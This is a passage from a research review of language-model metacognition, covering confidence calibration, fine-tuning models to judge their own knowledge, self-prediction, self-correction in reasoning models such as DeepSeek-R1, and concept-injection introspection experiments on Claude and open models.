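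The two Llama models have the same architecture, so post-training and the skills it brings must explain any real difference between them. On TriviaQA, the post-trained model's confidence was less informative, especially on science and technology questions, where the score fell from 0.256 to 0.140. On Natural Questions, the post-trained model scored slightly higher. These results suggest that post-training can change how informative a model's confidence is, but they don't support the claim that it generally makes confidence less informative.

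These figures may still change. Cacioli's original scoring program marked many right answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third for metacognitive information, and less accurate models no longer appeared to have more informative confidence. In a further check, 18.4 per cent of the answers that the improved program still rejected were right.

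*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that probabilities taken from a model's output tend to separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence the model states. Liu and colleagues report M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. The two ranges come from different models and tasks, and Cacioli's objection may apply to the first. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) adds that recent work disputes whether M-ratio is independent of skill at the task.

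The rating scale is part of the problem with stated confidence. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai in which over 75 per cent of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three numbers. A scale of 0 to 20 consistently improved metacognitive efficiency. The prompt's format can also matter. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses well, with an AUROC of about 0.87, but one format change lowered the average rating by about 3 points. Changing the scale or format does not alter the network, so a low score may partly reflect how the researchers asked.

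### Longer reasoning and self-assessment

In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models judge their answers better because they write out their working first. They ran five experiments with 17 models from five series. According to Liu and colleagues, long reasoning raised accuracy but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Training small models on the written reasoning of large ones also reduced this ability. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

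One possible reason is that a written argument raises confidence in whatever it supports. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before answering increased the probability of the selected option, most of all when that option was wrong. Another possibility is that long reasoning removes the obvious errors and leaves subtle ones that are harder to detect. Researchers could test between these explanations by looking only at questions where the model gives the same answer with and without long reasoning. If confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well after long reasoning, the reasoning itself would be impairing the model's ability to judge its answers.

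*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In nine models, confidence ratings given after reasoning usually tracked accuracy better than ratings given before it. Both findings can be true, because a model has more information once it has written some working, but a very long argument may still be less useful for judging confidence than a short one. The study also found a failure of control, in that no model consistently reasoned longer when its confidence was low. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, while several open models did the opposite.

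Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, provides a useful pair of models. The battery asks a model to keep or withdraw each answer it gives and measures

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model had a $\Delta$ of 29.5 points in its ordinary version but only 1.5 in its reasoning version, which kept nearly all its answers. The reasoning version ranked fourth for accuracy among the models compared, and the ordinary version twelfth. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, by contrast, withdrew at least 91 per cent of its answers on every task, although all of them were right on four of the five tasks. Training for reasoning seems able to make a model keep too many answers or withdraw too many, though the monitoring signal may still be intact.

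### Scale, data and undisclosed designs

The battery covered 20 models, and Cacioli describes the effect of size as "architecture-dependent". On the task designed to test confidence, $\Delta$ fell with size in the Qwen family, from 30.1 to 11.2 points, and rose in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from 17.1 to 27.7. It hardly changed in Google's Gemma family. But the families also differ in training data and post-training. The largest Qwen model is a specialist in coding, so its low score may have nothing to do with size. OpenAI does not disclose the design of its models, which may differ from the others even though all are called transformers.

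Highly accurate models also make too few errors for precise comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average $\Delta$ of the 20 models, partly because it scored 93 points on a task with 88 questions. Its accuracy on that task was 97.7 per cent, so it got only two questions wrong. If it had kept one of those two answers instead of withdrawing it, its score for the task would have fallen to 43 points. That would have lowered a simple average over the five tasks by 10 points, enough for the model to lose first place.

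Ackerman's finding that newer models do better has a similar weakness, since newer models usually differ from older ones in size, data and training at once. Comparisons between models can show that models with the same broad type of network differ in self-knowledge, but they seldom show which of the other differences matters. Researchers have to change one thing and keep the network the same to find that out.

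### Training models to know what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested whether five small open models could judge what they know. They asked each model every question in two forms. The direct question asked for the answer, and the meta question asked only whether the model knew it. They asked the two in separate conversations, so the model could not judge itself by rereading its answer.

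The reward for each pair was

$$R = C + A$$

where $C$ is 1 if the direct answer is right and $A$ is 1 if the meta answer matches, meaning "yes" for a right answer or "no" for a wrong one. Rewarding $A$ alone would have let a model earn full marks by answering everything wrongly and saying that it knew nothing.

The usual method of training adjusts weights by tracing errors back through a single run of the network, which is awkward when the reward depends on two separate runs. Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead:

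1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add a different set of random changes, $\epsilon_i$, to the weights $\theta$ of each.
2. Ask every copy the paired questions and calculate its average reward.
3. Rescale the rewards to get $\hat F_i$, which is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the rest.
4. Move the original weights towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt, then repeat.

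$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The training questions came from TriviaQA. The type-2 d′ figures are based on the "yes" and "no" replies.

| Model | Type-2 d′ before | Type-2 d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
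| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The smallest Qwen model provides the clearest evidence, since its sensitivity rose more than fourfold while its accuracy fell slightly. After training, its sensitivity matched that of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which Park and colleagues did not train and which answered about twice as many questions correctly. Each trained model's architecture stayed the same, so a lack of suitable training, rather than a missing component, had been holding these models back.

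The trained models all reached similar results, whatever their starting point or size. A limit in the transformer design could explain this, but so could the same questions, the same reward and a similar amount of training. An architectural explanation would be more persuasive if further training stopped helping transformers but kept improving another type of network.

The gain carried over to a prompt that was not used in training and that allowed the models to reply "I don't know". The 3B model's choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge on 78.1 per cent of questions, up from 59.9 per cent. The model exercises control as well as monitoring here, since it withholds an answer it would otherwise have given.

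To test whether the models had learned only to recognise familiar subjects, Park and colleagues taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then ran the evolution strategy on TriviaQA as before. On the invented events, type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised judging its knowledge of them. But the share of meta answers that matched its knowledge fell from 53.9 to 49.0 per cent, which suggests that its replies carried more information about what it knew but its threshold for saying "yes" was badly set.

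The test rules out familiarity from before the experiment, but the model could still rely on familiarity gained during it. The model learned roughly half of the facts and got roughly half of the questions right, so recognising the questions it had practised would work almost as well as knowing which answers it could recall. A stricter test would show the model all of the questions but only half of the answers.

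It is also unclear how much of what the models learned was about themselves. A second model trained to predict which trivia questions small models tend to get right might predict Qwen's successes just as well. A test of privileged access requires that comparison, and Park and colleagues' experiments on knowledge do not include it.

### Predicting oneself and predicting a near-twin

Binder and colleagues did make that comparison, and the models they trained predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. A typical task was to predict the second character of the model's reply to a given prompt. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out a weakness in this design. Two models with different training data and learning tendencies may predict each other poorly for that reason alone. A model is always most similar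 to itself, so it could predict itself best without any special access.

Song and colleagues therefore looked for observers that were nearly identical to the model. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies of the OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure came from the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences:

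$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The second measure, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, compared the probabilities of the model's possible replies to questions about the sentences' grammar. If model A has privileged access, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model, B.

Song and colleagues found no self-advantage in the first experiment. The average match within a model was not significantly better than the match between copies with different random starts, between base and post-trained versions, or between members of the same family. Only unrelated models matched less well, and the correlation was just 0.03 lower. A second experiment on predicting words also showed no self-advantage, even with nonsense sentences and random strings, which had no correct continuation that could make the models agree.

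The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood them. But the correlation between these answers and those implied by the probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A correlation this weak leaves little room for a self-advantage to appear.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report the opposite result with a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. There were four tasks:

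- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply the model would give to a prompt.
- Predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length.
- Identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its replies.
- Write indirect clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model must guess it.

On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.021$). The models had no special training for these tasks, unlike those in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

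The disagreement probably comes mainly from the choice of observers. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with others from their test set, most from different developers, and did not report adjusting for how similar the models were. Song and colleagues would expect a self-advantage in that comparison even if no model had privileged access. The clue-writing task is especially prone to this problem, because a copy of the same model shares the writer's word associations whether or not the writer has any self-knowledge.

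The tasks also require different kinds of access. Song and colleagues asked for replies that reflect a comparison of probabilities, which a model seldom needs to make explicit. A model can predict its next few words by beginning the computation that would produce them. This access could be privileged without involving a second-order representation, as with Binder's experiment.

The results on ethical dilemmas may have an even simpler explanation. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the prompt, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model's answer came closer to the one it gives after long reasoning because it was thinking harder about the dilemma, which is a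 first-order process.

Scale is a less likely reason for the conflicting results, since Song and colleagues found no self-advantage among their largest models and both studies included Llama 3.3 70B. Closed models could still have an ability that open ones lack, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, but developers of closed models rarely release the nearly identical models needed to test for it.

Researchers could run a better experiment by having each OLMo copy predict both itself and the other copies on Introspect-Bench. If the copies predicted one another as well as themselves, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage. If each copy still predicted itself best, the advantage would have to come from its particular weights, because the copies share an architecture and training data.

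## Language models correcting their own reasoning

A model can decline a question if it judges that its answer may be wrong, but to correct the answer it also has to find a better one. Language models were bad at this in 2023. By early 2025, some were writing pages of reasoning in which they checked and reconsidered their work. Both generations were transformers, so the type of network alone cannot explain the change.

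### Revision without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again in light of the review. They allowed up to two rounds. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In the last column, a program with access to the correct answers stopped the process as soon as the model gave a correct one.

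| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | not given |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 36.5% | not given |

Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of them to this kind of stopping rule, which means the model doesn't have to monitor its own answers. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so GPT-3.5 could have ruled out each failed option and guessed at random up to twice more. That would have fixed half of its errors and raised its score to 87.9 per cent, almost the score in the table.

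Another reported gain came from a task where the request for a review stated the requirements more clearly than the original question did. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the original question, the first attempt scored 81.8 per cent and revision lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

Some arithmetic shows why revision is risky for a good model. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions, fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, then

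$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)f - as$$

GPT-4 answered 95.5 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly before revising, so revision could help only if the share of wrong answers it fixed was more than 21 times the share of right answers it spoiled. Huang and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones, and conclude that models cannot properly judge their own reasoning. But a model that is right three quarters of the time would show the same pattern if its monitoring were merely weak. The request may also have done harm, since asking a model to report serious problems can lead it to find some. With a milder request, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by only one question in 200 on each task.

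### Reflection under reinforcement learning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to have learned to correct itself. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and gave it no worked examples of reflection. The training program had the model attempt each problem 16 times and gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a right final answer and the required format. It then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

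$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all have the required format. Each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes everything the model wrote in the right attempts more likely. If the model happened to check its work in those four, it will check more often in future, but training can't strengthen checking if the model never does it.

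The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The number of times it used any of ten words chosen as signs of reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. However, its answers also grew much longer, so the increase does not show that a larger share of the text was reflective. The list also included "but" and "however", which need not signal reflection. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000 of training. The engineers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may partly explain why the word became more common.

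DeepSeek-AI also published an example of an "aha moment", in which the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. Its first steps after restarting repeat algebra that was already right, and the paper does not show what the restart corrected.

Some of this behaviour was present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 500 maths questions, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha" and proposed to verify the problem. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. A likely source of the habit is the base model's training data, which according to DeepSeek-AI contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions another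 team's replication in which a model learned complex self-correction without exclamations like "aha".

### Two small models and a number game

If training can only strengthen what a base model already does, two base models that behave differently should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

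Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base transformers with about three billion parameters each, received the same reinforcement learning. Both began with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 per cent, while Llama finished at about 30 per cent.

Gandhi and colleagues then had another language model count four behaviours in the written reasoning:

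- **Verification** is checking a result, for example by noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high.
- **Backtracking** is dropping an approach that is not working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting** is breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining** is starting from the target and working out what would lead to it.

Verification and backtracking correspond roughly to monitoring and control, while the other two behaviors are ways of planning. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama 3.1 70B, which is over twenty times its size and seldom backtracked, so size alone does not explain the difference.

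Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these four behaviours caused Qwen's progress by training Llama to use them. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly trained Llama on 1,000 solutions to Countdown problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in prescribed styles. In a separate experiment, they instead trained Llama on general mathematical text selected by how often the four behaviours appeared in it.

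| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or filler as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| Examples of the four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| The same behaviours, but only wrong final answers | Same as with right answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of them | Limited improvement |

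The filler control shows that the benefit did not come entirely from the extra computation a transformer gets from writing a longer answer. Training on empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

The result with wrong answers is more surprising, but the content of the examples may still have mattered. An example that ends with a wrong answer can still contain correct multiplication and a sensible decision to abandon a route because 280 is too high. Llama could learn how to search from such an example without learning the solution. A stricter control would keep the phrases but scramble the judgements, so that the examples showed good routes being rejected and bad ones accepted.

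When Llama had been given examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning also made it verify and backtrack more, but set subgoals and chain backwards less. Subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the examples paired either one with backtracking alone.

These experiments are strong evidence that Llama's architecture was not what held it back, because it went from about 30 per cent to Qwen's level without a new module or an internal loop. The first comparison could not have shown this, because Qwen and Llama differ in details of design as well as in training, but the later experiments compare Llama with itself. Architecture may still matter, since both models can reread what they have written, and a network that could not use its own earlier output might gain nothing from the same examples.

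These results are less informative about where Qwen got its habits. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one poor in them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with instructions to make sure the behaviours appeared in the rich set. The experiment shows that training on such text can give Llama the habits, but the text was partly written to contain them. Qwen's pretraining data remain the most likely source of its habits, though the study did not examine them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also found distinct patterns in different base models under reinforcement learning, so the contrast is probably not limited to Qwen and Llama.

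It is also unclear how much of the improvement depended on the checks being correct. In Countdown, a model that backtracks tries more combinations, and the extra attempts would help even if it chose at random when to abandon one. The filler control does not test this, because filler contains no attempts. Gandhi and colleagues report that scores rose and the behaviours became more frequent, but not how often the checks were correct.

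### How often reflection changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how reflection affects the answers of eight reasoning models. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model to problems from five sets of competition and school mathematics. They had a language model mark every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. Human checkers accepted 94 per cent of a sample of these marks.

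Over 90 per cent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures understate the usefulness of reflection, because most first answers were right and a good monitor should confirm a right answer. The share of errors that reflection repaired is more informative. Kang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with and without a detector that stopped it at its first answer, so this share can be roughly estimated. The last column gives the estimate, which is the gain from continuing divided by the share of problems the model got wrong when stopped.

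| Problems | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Errors repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| Average | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

By this estimate, reflection repaired about a fifth of the errors. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the detector sometimes stops the model in the wrong place. Stopping lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, but when Kang and colleagues measured reflection directly, it added at most 3.5 points in any of the eight models.

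More fundamentally, the method leaves out any correction that happens before the first answer. A model might try three approaches to a geometry problem, abandon two and then state an answer, and Kang and colleagues would count all of this as the first try. On harder problems the first answer came later in the text, so the method probably misses more correction on the problems that most need it. Their finding applies to rechecking a finished answer, but much of the backtracking in Countdown happens before the model has one.

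Kang and colleagues also tested what reflection contributes to training. They made six versions of the training data by cutting solutions off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two ordinary models on each version with the same number of tokens. Training on the longest version raised accuracy by 4.05 points over the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflections for only 0.3. Similarly, repeated refinement during training helped the Hierarchical Reasoning Model even when it answered in a single pass.

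Examples of successful correction also did not teach the models to correct themselves. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions that contained a repaired error from none to all. Llama 3.1 8B replaced a wrong answer with a right one at its next attempt 5.0 per cent of the time when no solutions contained a repaired error, and 5.3 per cent when all of them did. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 4.1 and 3.6 per cent. This resembles the Countdown result, where wrong answers made little difference to Llama. But even the solutions without a repaired error contained plenty of checking, so the experiment did not test what happens when checking is absent.

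### Repeating the same mistake

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which makes errors relatively easy to notice. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a more open task. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

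Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not come from the existing test. The models either invented questions or looked for trick questions elsewhere. Three language models judged the questions. The program then showed each model which of its questions had failed, prompted it to explain the failure and write itself advice, and had it try again with that advice.

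The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 per cent. But when a second attempt failed, it repeated the earlier kind of failure 85 per cent of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce 75 per cent, because a few kinds of failure were very common. In one case o4-mini picked a riddle about lily pads and argued that it was not part of the test, although it is a standard item. After reflecting, the model defended the riddle and picked it again.

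Weatherhead and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to having a second try. Their own figures allow a rough check. If each failed question simply had the same chance of success again as in the first round, the models would have reached the following scores:

| Task | First round | Expected from a blind second try | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17.2% | 31.4% | 28.1% |
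| Find existing questions | 28.9% | 49.4% | 60.2% |

Their explanation fits the first task well. On the second, the models did about 11 points better than blind repetition, perhaps because knowing which riddles had failed helped them avoid those. The estimate is crude, since the failed questions may have come from the weaker models or the harder prompts. The judges may also have introduced errors, because they agreed only moderately with human graders.

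Simply telling the models to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. A full explanation of the failure did somewhat better on average, though the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. The program had already done the monitoring by identifying the failures, but the models still lacked a diagnosis they could act on.

The paper also reports that reasoning models gained less from reflection than the others did (0.036 against 0.111). Its results for individual models contradict this, since they average to a gain of about 0.216 for both the five reasoning models and the three others. The study therefore provides no good evidence that training for reasoning made models either worse or better at using reflection.

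### Controlling the length of reasoning

A model that monitors its progress should also be able to decide how long to keep reasoning. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 struggled to stay within a limit on reasoning length set in the prompt.

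These findings are compatible. Harder problems have more steps, so a model that works until it reaches an answer will write more without estimating difficulty. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more on easier problems once they had an answer. But to obey a limit, a model needs some estimate of how much it has written and has to act on it. R1 may have lacked the estimate, or it may have had one and failed to act on it. Stopping R1 partway through and asking how many tokens it had used would be a simple way to distinguish these possibilities.

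R1 often gained nothing from reasoning for longer. Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem had a range of reasoning lengths at which R1 did best, and that much longer reasoning was substantially less accurate. R1 tended to revisit ways of setting up the problem that it had already examined, which they call rumination. Length need not have caused all these errors, because R1 will also produce long, wrong answers when it is stuck. But limiting the length of its reasoning greatly reduced the computation with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that R1 was bad at judging when to stop. Training could probably change this. In a small trial, Marjanović and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping to a length limit and found a trade-off between keeping to the limit and accuracy.

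### Wording, correction and monitoring

Reflective wording can impress readers without making answers more accurate. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) used a prompt that made models plan, monitor and evaluate their work in separate stages. In blind comparisons, people found Qwen3-8B's reasoning under this prompt more trustworthy than its reasoning under other prompts 84 per cent of the time. The questions they saw came from two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the staged prompt scored 91.65 per cent, while a plain request for an answer scored 91.72 per cent. On the other benchmark, which tests error correction, the staged prompt and an older reflective prompt both scored 82.56 per cent.

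The same study suggests that acknowledging a possible error often doesn't lead to a better answer. Under the other prompts, Qwen acknowledged a possible error in 51 per cent of the cases where it had made one, identified the actual error in 28 per cent, and improved its answer in 16 per cent. With the staged prompt, it identified the error in 58 per cent of cases and improved its answer in 50 per cent. The percentages are based on only about 43 errors under the other prompts and 24 under the staged one, and the errors were not on the same questions, so the threefold increase in the rate of improved answers is a rough figure.

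The staged prompt's effect also depended on the model. The prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K from 80.7 to 69.6 per cent, perhaps because following the format left the model less able to do the mathematics. Elenjical and colleagues capped every answer at 2,048 tokens, which severely limited Qwen. Qwen scored at most 5.9 per cent on their AIME problems, but 82.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME in Kang and colleagues' study, where it used almost 19,000 tokens per problem.

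Correction is effective if it improves answers more than the same number of fresh attempts would. It can be effective without reflective wording. Late in its Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one. Correction can also be effective without the model monitoring itself, because a program or another agent can point out the error, as happened with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and in the experiments where Huang and colleagues stopped GPT-3.5 at the right answer.

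A model's correction counts as guided by monitoring only if the model's own assessment determines what it changes. At a minimum, the model should revise wrong answers more often than right ones. That pattern is not enough, since a model may change its answers most on hard questions, where it is more often wrong, without having assessed anything. Liu and colleagues cite a stricter proposal by Fleig-Goldstein, who asks for observable evidence that a model changed its strategy when the task changed and that it would have performed worse otherwise.

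The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the most direct experiment would be easy to repeat on newer ones. Researchers could take Llama after its Countdown training, stop it just after it writes a verdict such as "too high", and reverse the verdict. If Llama then accepts the bad combination, the written check controls the search. If it backtracks anyway, either the decision comes from a process not shown in the text or Llama now backtracks out of habit, regardless of the check. Reversing the verdict on a correct combination would help distinguish the two, because a habit would make Llama abandon right and wrong combinations equally often.

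## Language models detecting changes to their internal states

Reversing a verdict in a model's written reasoning changes the text that the model reads. Researchers can also change the model's activations while it processes unaltered text, then ask the model whether it noticed a change. Someone who sees only the conversation cannot detect the change, so a reliable report of it must depend on information from inside the network.

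### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried this on Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method, concept injection, makes use of the residual stream, a long list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. A concept such as bread appears there as a pattern, which an experimenter can extract and put back where it does not belong:

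1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply begins.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remainder, $v$, is the pattern specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, add the pattern to the residual stream $h$ at the same layer, with a strength of $\alpha$:

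$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The experimenter also runs trials without an injection to count false alarms. Injections need to be moderately strong, because models usually miss weak ones and respond to very strong ones by rambling about the concept or writing gibberish.

A second language model graded Claude's replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a model could succeed by working out what had happened from its own text. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

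Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state did. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, in which the model registers a fact about its state instead of just turning the state into words.

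The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" without having registered anything beforehand. Asking whether it detects an unexpected thought is a better test, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

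Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". It also did about as well (18 per cent) when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it was probably not claiming detection just to bring up the injected word.

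The ability depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 without that explanation whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. Both Claude models date from 2025, so the 20 per cent figure may not describe current models.

### Noticing without naming

Lindsey's score requires a model both to detect an injection and to name the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) scored detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. The first two rows of the table show the results at each model's best layer, counting only coherent replies.

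| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses had little relation to the injected concept. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words, especially "apple". If they had partial access to the concept, more of their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

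Even correct names may be a side effect of the injection, which makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept whether or not it has recognised it. Several results fit this explanation. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. When they planted the concept's name earlier in the conversation, naming improved by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, and correct ones 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to have detected a disturbance and started with a stock guess, which the continuing injection sometimes overrode.

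A tendency to agree with strange questions may also account for part of the detection rate. At many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injection as often as it said so about itself. At the layer where detection peaked, it said this about another model less often, but at one strength it claimed to feel that it had hands 29 per cent of the time. It also agreed in 16.3 per cent of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree does not explain the whole detection rate, but 53.9 per cent probably overstates how much it detected.

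### How much depends on the prompt

A network can also contain a signal that does not appear in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. Traces of the injection remained available in the record of earlier tokens that a transformer keeps for its attention layers.

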